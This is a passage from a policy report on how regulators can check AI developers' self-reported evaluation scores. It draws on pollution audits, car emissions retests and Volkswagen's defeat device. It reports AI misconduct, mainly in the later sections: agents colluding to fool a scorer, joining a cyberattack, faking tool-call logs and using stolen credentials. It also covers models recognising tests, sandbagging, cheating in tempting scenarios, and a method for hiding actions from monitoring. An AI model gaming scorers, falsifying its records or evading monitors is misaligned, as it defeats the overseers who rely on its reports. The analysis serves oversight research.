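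The auditors' readings in the untreated group were very inaccurate, and about 29% falsely showed a plant meeting the standard. For particles in the air, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, whereas the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit. They put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of it, but the engineers found 19% there.

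The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come merely from hiring better firms. Some false reporting continued, though. Auditors at plants under the new system still put 39% of particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the engineers' checks.

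The treated plants also polluted less than the untreated plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty untreated plants account for part of this gap, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of extreme readings. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the share of readings that met the standard hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator took its harshest measures, such as cutting off the electricity, in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit.

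The experiment can't show how much of this came from retaking readings, because every treated plant got the whole package. The researchers didn't have enough plants to test each part separately, and they expected the parts to depend on one another. For example, if plants had still chosen their auditors, an auditor could have gained more business by being known as lenient than he risked losing through a retest.

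Two findings hint at the separate effects of bonuses and retests. Reported pollution at treated plants jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. At untreated plants, auditors reported more accurately after engineers had recently checked one of their clients. Duflo and colleagues regard this second finding as tentative, but it is the closest the study comes to showing that retests work on their own.

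The same researchers ran a second experiment in Gujarat, on 960 plants according to J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*. They doubled the rate of official inspections for the treated plants and assigned the extra ones at random. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in a paper of the same title, found that compliance rose only slightly, and they suspect that the random inspections were poorly targeted. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and some of those it expected to pollute most as many as ten times. In the researchers' simulations, the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

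Both experiments support starting spot-checks with results near a threshold. The first shows that false readings cluster just below the limit, and the second suggests that extra random inspections do little on their own. An AI regulator could also identify these results easily, because the reports show which scores are close to the threshold.

### How the United States retests new cars

US vehicle regulation is closer to AI self-reporting because manufacturers test their own products. TransportPolicy.net's *US: Compliance and Enforcement* describes the process. Every new model needs an EPA certificate before it goes on sale. To get one, the manufacturer tests the vehicle and submits the results, and the EPA may order a confirmatory test. Later stages include an audit of newly built vehicles, tests of cars already in use, and recalls.

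According to EPA's *Vehicle Certification and Compliance Testing*, the agency's laboratory tests "a portion" of new cars and trucks to confirm that they meet the standards and verify manufacturers' fuel economy figures. The page gives no percentage, so an AI regulator can't take a current retest rate from it.

The rules for choosing cars are clearer. Federal regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile in August 2026, require a confirmatory test if the same vehicle configuration has previously failed an emission standard, or if its emissions exceed a set percentage of the limit. The EPA sets that percentage for each model year. If the agency doesn't run the test, the manufacturer must, according to J. J. Keller's *Review of fuel economy, CO2 emissions, and carbon-related exhaust emission data*, which covers fuel economy testing. A car that passes narrowly therefore gets a second test even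 when the EPA's laboratory is busy.

An AI regulator could copy this rule by requiring developers to repeat any evaluation with a result above, say, 80% of the threshold. For the fictional developer's cyber evaluation, where the threshold is 50%, the cutoff would be 40%, so its 41% result would require a second test. The developer would run that test itself, so it wouldn't count as a rerun in this report's terms, and a dishonest developer could falsify both results. But the second test would probably have repeated the 24 crashed tasks, at no cost to the regulator.

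The EPA also tests used vehicles, usually one to seven years old, to see whether their emission controls still work. The equivalent for AI would be to test the model customers are using some months after its release, which could reveal that the developer had changed it since reporting the result. A second laboratory test would not have been enough to expose Volkswagen, because its cars were programmed to detect the test.

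### From thousands of plants to ten developers

Gujarat's regulator oversees about 20,000 plants, and an experiment on just 473 of them, with half chosen at random, was enough to measure an average effect. Ten AI developers would be too few for a comparable experiment, and a regulator would learn little about deterrence from whether one or two of them changed their behaviour.

The most striking result from Gujarat also applies only partly to self-reported evaluations. Random assignment and central payment removed the auditors' reason to please their clients. When a developer reports on its own model, there is no auditor to reassign, so only the retests apply directly. The full set of reforms is a better guide to how a regulator should hire and pay contracted evaluators.

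Another difference between cars and AI models is that carmakers and the EPA use a prescribed test, while AI developers choose their own. A carmaker therefore has to explain a large gap between its result and the EPA's, but even identical runs of an AI test can differ by several points. This makes it harder for an AI regulator to prove that a result was false, so it must check a larger share of results to create the same risk of a fine.

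If a model comes with only ten results, sampling barely reduces the work, since a 95% chance of finding a single false one requires checking all ten. But when there are few developers, a regulator could reasonably check every result close to a threshold. A company that knows these results will be checked has more reason to report them honestly than if a check were only likely. The regulator can then keep secret which tasks it chooses and which of the remaining results it will check.

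For the 20 releases in this example, the checkers could check all the close results and one of the others, chosen at random, from each release. Each of the others would then have at least a 10% chance of being checked, above the 8.3% needed to deter a false report worth $100 million. But if the checkers recognise only 80% of false results, the chance of catching one could fall to 8%, which is slightly too low. Choosing two from each release would raise that chance to at least 16% and add 20 checks a year.

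## How each check can be gamed

Spot checks deter false reports only if the checker can recognise them. A company that wants to mislead the checker will prepare for the check by tidying its files for an auditor or adjusting its model for a tester.

### Gaming a process audit

The simplest method is to write or alter the records after the test. The fictional developer could write its test plan after seeing the 41%, or delete the logs of an unwelcome run. Records made this way tend to look too clean, because real tests leave a trail of failed starts, corrections and complaints about broken equipment. An auditor should be suspicious if the file has none of these, or if someone created several months of records in one afternoon.

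The best defence is a time stamp that the developer doesn't control. Before the run, the developer sends the regulator a hash of its test plan, without revealing the plan itself. If the plan that the auditor later receives has the same hash, nobody has changed it. The harness can also send a hash of the logs every hour. But a time stamp only proves that a record existed by a certain date, not that it is accurate. A developer could also send hashes of three different plans and later produce the most convenient one, so the regulator should accept only one plan per run.

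A company can also keep an auditor away from a problem without falsifying anything, by narrowing the audit's scope. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the scope, timing and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information, under contracts that the public rarely sees. If the fictional developer invites an audit of its "reported evaluations", the auditor's findings could be accurate, but she will never look for unreported evaluations. It is a warning sign if the scope is defined by a list of documents instead of a question, or if it stops just before the release decision. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to change the scope when problems emerge and to set their own criteria.

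OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four outside assessors show how much an audit depends on its terms of access and publication. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that the assessors get access to checkpoints, source code, training data and staff, as each assessment requires. He thinks this still falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. One assessor, Apollo Research, says that OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not merely unfavourable findings. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers learn that the company would not confirm something.

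A company that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one. Suppose each auditor has a 30% chance of passing the fictional evaluation despite its faults, independently of the others. If the company can privately sound out five, the chance that at least one will pass it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Readers of the published opinion would not know about the other four. False passes were common in Gujarat when plants chose their own auditors, but there don't seem to be comparable figures for AI.

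Auditor shopping may show up as a change of auditor shortly before an opinion is due, or as an auditor whose clients always pass. The surest remedy is for someone other than the company to appoint the auditor. Failing that, a regulator could require the company to name every auditor it approached and say why each engagement ended. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to prevent shopping, disclosure of financial ties, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and the industry.

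Finally, a company can have procedures that exist only for show. The forms are complete, but the reviewers never send anything back and the staff describe their work differently from the manual. Interviews are the best way to discover this. Without his manager in the room, the engineer who ran the 200 cyber tasks could be asked what he did when the connection dropped. The breast implant maker PIP had its staff hide evidence before announced visits, so the auditor should give little notice. Employees may still be afraid to talk, so an auditor depends on whistleblower protections like those in California's SB 53 even if nobody files a formal complaint.

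### Gaming a rerun

The developer can supply a special version of the model for testing. In April 2025, Meta did something similar on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people vote on chatbots' answers. It entered a version of its new Llama 4 Maverick model that differed from the one it had released to the public. The entered version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the variant's answers as longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. When LMArena tested the released version, it ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AiNews reported.

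This was not clearly fraud. Meta had put "Experimental" in the variant's name, and the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Neowin reports that a Meta executive denied manipulating the model to raise its scores. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena then tightened its rules. Outsiders noticed the difference quickly because they could use the released model themselves.

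A dishonest developer trying to hide a dangerous ability would want to send the tester a weaker model than the one it sells. Sending a stronger model is less of a problem. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released model, so the test results were more likely to overstate the danger than to hide it. A tester who can't compare the models' hashes can repeat part of the test after release through an ordinary customer account.

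A developer that knows the tasks can train the model on them, either teaching it the answers to get a high score or teaching it to decline the tasks to get a low one. In both cases, the model's scores on the known tasks should differ from its scores on new tasks of similar difficulty. That difference doesn't prove cheating, because models can pick up published tasks from the internet, as they did with SWE-bench Verified. Whether or not the developer cheated, the tester needs unpublished tasks and has to replace them once the developer may have seen them.

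A developer can weaken a test without changing the model by giving the tester a slow connection, only three days, or only a version that refuses harmful requests. The tester's logs will show the errors and delays. She should publish what access she asked for and what she got, and report the test as inconclusive if the access was too limited. Otherwise the developer can present a low score as good news.

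If the test runs on the developer's servers, its staff can also watch what the tester does. They could copy her tasks for later training, prepare excuses before she has finished, or change the model partway through. The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging, which makes copying harder. The tester can repeat some early tasks at the end to detect a change of model, though she would probably miss a small one.

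### The cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed an official test for years because their software detected when they were being tested. The company admitted this in its *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the U.S. Department of Justice.

The official emissions test runs a car on rollers through a published pattern of driving. In 2006, supervisors at Volkswagen realised that the company couldn't design a diesel engine that would meet new American limits on nitrogen oxides and still attract enough buyers. Their engineers wrote software that recognised the test pattern. It kept emissions within the limit during a test but cut back the emission controls on the road, where the car sometimes emitted 35 times the limit.

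In 2012, some Volkswagen customers' cars developed faults, and the company's engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They changed the software to check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since nobody turns it during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the update in existing cars during maintenance and told regulators that it was an improvement.

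The Volkswagens would have passed the official test again if it had been repeated, but a different test, on the road, exposed them. Researchers at West Virginia University measured three vehicles for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, and the two Volkswagens emitted up to about 40 times the limit.

Volkswagen learned of these results in March 2014 but did not reveal the cause for another 17 months. California's air regulator ran more tests and asked increasingly detailed questions. The company's employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems, and offered repairs. Their explanations were plausible, as a dropped connection would be for a low AI score. The regulator also asked whether a larger engine had the same problem. In March 2015, employees of Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, said it did not, although that engine also had cheating software.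 The regulator approved the cars the next day.

The regulators had more success when they threatened to refuse certificates for the 2016 models. Supervisors at the company approved a script that would have hidden the cheating at a meeting in August 2015, but an employee ignored their instructions and explained that the cars treated their emissions differently in the laboratory. The company formally admitted it two weeks later.

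Internal records then showed that the cheating was deliberate. In 2006 an engineer had warned colleagues by email not to use the software as it was, because its only purpose was to beat the test. Other engineers objected that autumn, and a supervisor told them, in effect, to carry on and not get caught. In 2015 about 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, and some asked an outside engineering firm to delete its copies. Volkswagen later recovered many of the files. In March 2017 it pleaded guilty to three felony counts, including obstruction of justice, and agreed to a criminal fine of $2.8 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*.

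An auditor in 2007 could in principle have found the email, but probably not by reading the certification file. After the road test, investigators knew what to look for. The objections in 2006 suggest that private interviews with junior engineers might have uncovered the plan before the company sold any of these cars.

### When the model recognises the test

An AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, even if nobody programmed it to. Researchers call this ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". If it changes the result, it can mislead the developer as much as the regulator.

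*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. It scored each model by AUROC, the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the three closed-source families. Models may be less likely to notice a test when nobody asks, and the real transcripts came from public sources, which may not resemble any company's traffic. Chinese models rose in a few months from almost no test awareness to near the American level, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

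A model can recognise a test and still behave as it otherwise would. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that some studies found little change in behaviour when models remarked on being tested. Anthropic tries to measure the link between awareness and behaviour using readings of the model's internal activity. It reported that these readings connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company barely estimates whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much, and a regulator can't correct the result without those estimates.

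Telling a model that it is being tested can shift the results in either direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put a closely related Anthropic model in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions said that this was a test of behaviour. The same statement hardly changed how often its predecessor cheated. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

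OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six models they compared did worse in a safety test than in similar real work, by about 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The size of the gap is uncertain because the test cases only roughly matched the real ones. The test measured whether a model respected warnings. Models did so in 61% of the attempts where they had guessed this purpose, but in only 23% of those where they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions. In a separate experiment, telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose substantially raised or lowered its score.

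Such tests still have some value. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use. It warns, however, that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognize as a test, so a regulator can't assume that last year's test still works.

Most of these figures come from tests of how models behave, not what they can do. For the fictional 41%, the worry is that a model might deliberately underperform ("sandbagging", as researchers call it). According to Anthropic's 2026 risk report, a model could do this on human instructions or by its own choice, for example to improve its chances of release (reported in Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). An auditor may find a record of human instructions, as investigators found Volkswagen's emails,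 but there may be none if the model acted unprompted.

Testers can at least avoid claiming too much. One outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a test's results with a measure of how recognisable the test is. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes an audit that ends with a limited claim about what the evidence supports, instead of a capability score. A regulator can also ask for records of the model's behaviour in real use, which serve the same purpose as the measurements on the road.

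### What each check catches in the other

A rerun can expose falsified records, a lenient auditor or sham procedures if the fault affected the score, because tidy records don't change what a model can do. A process audit can expose a manipulated rerun. Training records may show that the company made a special version of the model for the rerun or trained it on the tester's tasks, and server records may show that someone slowed the tester's connection or read her prompts. A narrow scope is harder to overcome, because a company that sets the terms of both checks can exclude the same problem from each.

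A company can also defeat both checks by falsifying its logs and supplying a model that produces the same false score, so that the rerun appears to confirm the records. Volkswagen's paperwork and laboratory results matched in this way. Unless an employee speaks up, the tester's best chance of detecting the deception is to examine the released product under ordinary conditions. Both checks can also miss a stronger model that the company uses internally and never mentions, although payments for computing time may reveal it.

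Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels and say that the top two aren't yet feasible. Only the highest would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company, and even that level might not be enough if a model underperforms in both the developer's test and the regulator's. The scores would match, the records would be accurate, and no employee would know there was anything to report.

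## Who does the checking, what it costs and who pays

Even an honest auditor with full access to the files will miss the 24 crashed tasks if she can't tell a dropped connection from an ordinary failure. People with this skill are scarce. The Frontier Model Forum says few outside organisations can assess the leading models rigorously and securely.

### The people each check needs

A process audit of the fictional cyber evaluation needs someone who understands how evaluations go wrong, someone who knows how real attacks work, and someone trained in auditing. A rerun also needs engineers to operate the harness and a safe place to run the model.

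| Skill or resource | Use in a records audit | Use in a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation science | Recomputing the score, judging the elicitation | Planning the runs, working out the margin of error |
| Knowledge of cyberattacks | Judging whether the tasks resemble real attacks | Writing new tasks, getting the model to do its best |
| Audit practice | Tracing the 82 to the logs, finding missing runs, interviewing staff | Keeping records that would survive a dispute |
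| Engineering | Reading the harness and the scoring script | Installing and repairing the harness, running thousands of attempts |
| Secure computing | A protected place to read confidential files | A sealed network for a model without its safeguards |

*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports the views of Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. He also argues that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless to them as none. His staffing rule is probably too strict for checking a single score, but the team still needs at least one person who can do the job of the engineer who wrote the scoring script.

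Skilled people also can't make up for gaps in the science. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says that results become less accurate as testers move from single models to systems and groups of agents, because more things can vary.

A rerun needs secure computing because a model without its safeguards can do damage even during a test. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of cyber evaluations at two of its outside testing partners. A regulator that reruns the 200 cyber tasks therefore needs specialists to watch the model and a network it can't escape.

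Some tests draw on classified information, for example about weapons. The Frontier Model Forum thinks outside help is particularly useful for these tests because the developer may lack the data or expertise. The outside testers would need security clearances, and the developer might never see the tasks, so it would struggle to explain why its score differed from theirs.

Regulators can bring in some of these people. The EU's scientific panel has had 60 independent experts since June 2026, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported that in February 2025 the US government's AI institute chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to test models on its behalf. Scale argued that governments would otherwise have to spend time and money on their own testing infrastructure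 and still wouldn't meet the demand. It may be right, but its main business is supplying training data for AI, so the companies it tests could also be its customers.

### How New York City's reviewers missed breaches

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of the automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. An audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025 found the department's enforcement "ineffective", partly because its compliance reviews were inaccurate, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

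The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the department had missed, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had found one. The figures don't show how many companies broke the law, because the 17 instances are unconfirmed and one company could account for several.

The department had problems besides a lack of technical skill. It had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or didn't post their bias audits, according to a summary on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, also list inconsistent handling of complaints, incomplete documentation, little proactive enforcement and inadequate reviews of the bias audits. Of these, only the reviews clearly depend on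 expertise.

If all the potential breaches were real, the department recognised about 6% of them. At that rate, an AI regulator that checked every result it received would still fall short of the 8.3% chance of detection needed to deter a false report worth $100 million in the earlier example. It would learn of the problem only if someone re-examined a sample of its work, as the Comptroller did in New York.

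### What a rerun costs

The computing bill for a rerun depends heavily on the number of attempts at each task. If one attempt at a cyber task costs $5, one attempt at each of the 200 tasks costs $1,000, and ten attempts at each cost $10,000. With 200 attempts at each task, the most that Google gave Gemini 3 Pro, the bill is $200,000.

Real benchmarks can be expensive even without so many attempts. One run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $17,000 to $50,000 at the settings compared earlier. A regulator averaging five such runs would pay about $87,000 to $249,000.

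Staff can easily cost more than that. Apollo Research is sending a team of six to work inside OpenAI for four months, thezvi reports. If we assume each person costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, the team would cost $600,000 for the four months.

Developing new tests also costs money. The European Commission's €9 million tender has six lots averaging €1.5 million each, though the money also pays for other work, such as threat modelling.

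A process audit can be much cheaper than a rerun, since an auditor who reads 40 short transcripts has no computing bill. But if the transcripts are too long for people to read, the auditor has to pay for AI to read them, which can cost more than the computing for a rerun.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

This happened when outsiders investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages, and many of them worked together on ways to fool the scorer. About 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

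In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated what the agents had done and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They worked mainly from the agents' messages and transcripts, so the investigation was largely a records audit.

OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises, from the evening of 29 July. They worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited them back for two days on 5 August to clarify how it had built the datasets, and for two more on 15 August because they had noted in their second report that the data were incomplete. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained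 about 1,300 transcripts.

To find out how much was still missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but because of gaps in individual transcripts, they could see only a little over 90% of it. Other auditors who check records could use the same method. For example, the fictional developer's auditor could pick payments for computing time at random and look for the run that each one paid for.

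In at least 96 of the transcripts, agents had faked tool calls, so the log showed one command when the agent had run another. The investigators found fakes that were small, obvious tests, but couldn't rule out subtler ones. Even if the company is honest, a records auditor can't assume that its raw logs are accurate, because the model may have altered them.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier message boards and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request, and could not examine the company's safeguards or planned fixes. They also couldn't query the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers no longer had access to the model either.

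The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is roughly $300 per transcript, excluding salaries. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents involved in the attack.

The reading agents made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data for a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised an episode in which an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, but the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues found no specific case in which Sol had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

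Greenblatt called the effort a "slop-vestigation", according to The Next Web. The publication also objects that the same company supplied the tool, funded the work and was its subject. The investigators reply that they couldn't have done the work in the time available without AI. That is surely true, but it doesn't justify relying on one company's model. If the company under investigation allows it, an auditor could have another developer's model read a sample of the same transcripts, then compare the two models' accounts.

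### Paying the evaluators

OpenAI says it offers all its outside assessors money, free use of its models, or both, and that this compensation never depends on the result. It doesn't say how much it pays. Some assessors decline payment. METR accepts free credits but no fee, and *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR says it takes no funding from the leading laboratories.

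The best argument for letting companies hire or invite their own evaluators is that they get access quickly. The Hugging Face investigators began work 16 days after the attack ended, on the day they agreed terms with OpenAI. By contrast, the EU's cybersecurity agency waited five months for Mythos 5. Companies can also be more helpful to people they have invited. Nine OpenAI researchers spoke to the investigators in some depth, and by the last visit the company had raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute.

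Critics think this help makes evaluators too dependent on the companies. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out that many evaluators are small organisations that could come to rely on one client. Their staff may still own shares in a developer they used to work for, or hope to work for one later. Koivula and Tlaie cite research on financial auditing, which found that such incentives bias findings in management's favour. They also cite Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at Enron while earning millions from the company in consulting fees. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both of California's new auditor laws, also sees a possible conflict of interest when evaluators sign contracts with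 the companies they test.

An evaluator that refuses a fee still depends on the company for access. Wijk and colleagues admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting. They stand by their conclusions and deserve credit for disclosing this, but a reader can't tell which passages would otherwise have been harsher.

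Personal ties can also raise doubts. Curi reports that one of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials answer such complaints by saying the field has always been small and people who have worked at the labs are well suited to evaluating models.

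### Pooled and public money

In Gujarat, the experimenters paid the pollution auditors from a central pool, and AI developers could likewise pay into a fund that someone else controls. Koivula and Tlaie point to an older example of companies acting together. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which became the first TÜV. These collective origins did not provide lasting protection, however. PIP hired another TÜV company, TÜV Rheinland, to approve the quality system at its breast implant factory.

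The industry could easily afford these checks. If each check costs $200,000, as in the earlier example, and the regulator makes 40 a year, the total is $8 million. Ten developers sharing it equally would pay $800,000 each, or 0.002% of a $40 billion turnover. Governments could also afford this, and if they paid, companies would have no say in an evaluator's income.

But neither arrangement would change who controls the model. If a public fund had bought the $400,000 of credits for the Hugging Face investigation, the money would have gone to OpenAI, which could still have refused to raise the limits or share more transcripts. So an evaluator with public money also needs a right to access, such as the Commission's power to set minimum speeds for its tests.

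### Who may edit the findings

OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. A tester may use her work in noncommercial research publications, but only after OpenAI has approved the text in writing. OpenAI treats the outputs of an unreleased model as confidential, along with anything the tester creates by using it. Under these terms, the regulator's tester, who scored the fictional model at 54%, would need the developer's approval to publish that score before the release. One excerpt exempts results from models already on general release, which is another reason to repeat part of a test after the release. The excerpts are illustrations, and individual contracts may differ.

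OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR disclosed that its report on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from both the communications and legal teams at OpenAI. Lawyers might well need to check for trade secrets, but it is less clear why the communications team should have to approve an independent test.

The terms have varied a lot since then. The table includes a pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, for which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher.

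| Work for or at OpenAI in 2026 | Control over the public version |
|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| Monitoring pilot, July–August | OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
| Hugging Face investigation, July–August | OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the investigators could state whether important material was missing |
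| Apollo's assessment, from November | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain their effect |

Redactions can remove a lot of evidence even when the evaluators don't think any conclusion is hidden. The private report on the Hugging Face attack quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. For the monitoring pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

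Anthropic has promised terms similar to Apollo's. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that embedded evaluators would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Krywko reports that Anthropic would keep the right to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, expects companies to still make these decisions for political and commercial reasons. Her suspicion is reasonable, because a company could call almost any detail of how it trains its models proprietary.

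### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo and three other organisations on 16 November 2026. Their tasks differ, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi describe:

- Apollo will examine whether models try to subvert their developers' intentions. It will test four claims: that training didn't encourage this, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. It will publish two reports.
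- METR will look for harmful or unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. The scope of a second assessment, on monitoring, is still under discussion.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which examine how models behave. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 would also cover how test results affect release decisions.
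- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

None of these assignments checks a reported capability score like the fictional 41%. Transluce comes closest because it will examine tests that OpenAI designed. Goodfire's work is largely what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, in which outsiders lend a developer their expertise. thezvi also objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which a management-system audit would do.

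Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the agreements fall well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised, because OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but other critics make similar complaints. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

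OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. But its rule on contacts is still a serious weakness. Volkswagen's engineers objected to the company's cheating software years before regulators discovered it. Under these terms, an engineer in the same position at OpenAI could speak confidentially with Apollo only if the company had already approved him.

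Readers may also find Apollo's conclusions hard to check. OpenAI can limit how much of the supporting evidence Apollo publishes, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

More access can also make auditors less independent. Edwards thinks seating auditors among a company's employees invites "cultural capture", and Chiodo says auditors who go to the staff drinks on Friday find it harder to criticise people who have almost become their friends. A regulator could reduce this risk by rotating auditors, though each new team would need time to learn the company's systems.

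### Whether anyone has to fix the faults

An evaluator who finds a fault usually can't make the company correct it. In the monitoring pilot, the researchers found a method agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but CNA reports that the researchers hadn't verified this. Henry Papadatos, head of the campaign group SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies are doing is good but depends on their goodwill, which he doesn't think is enough.

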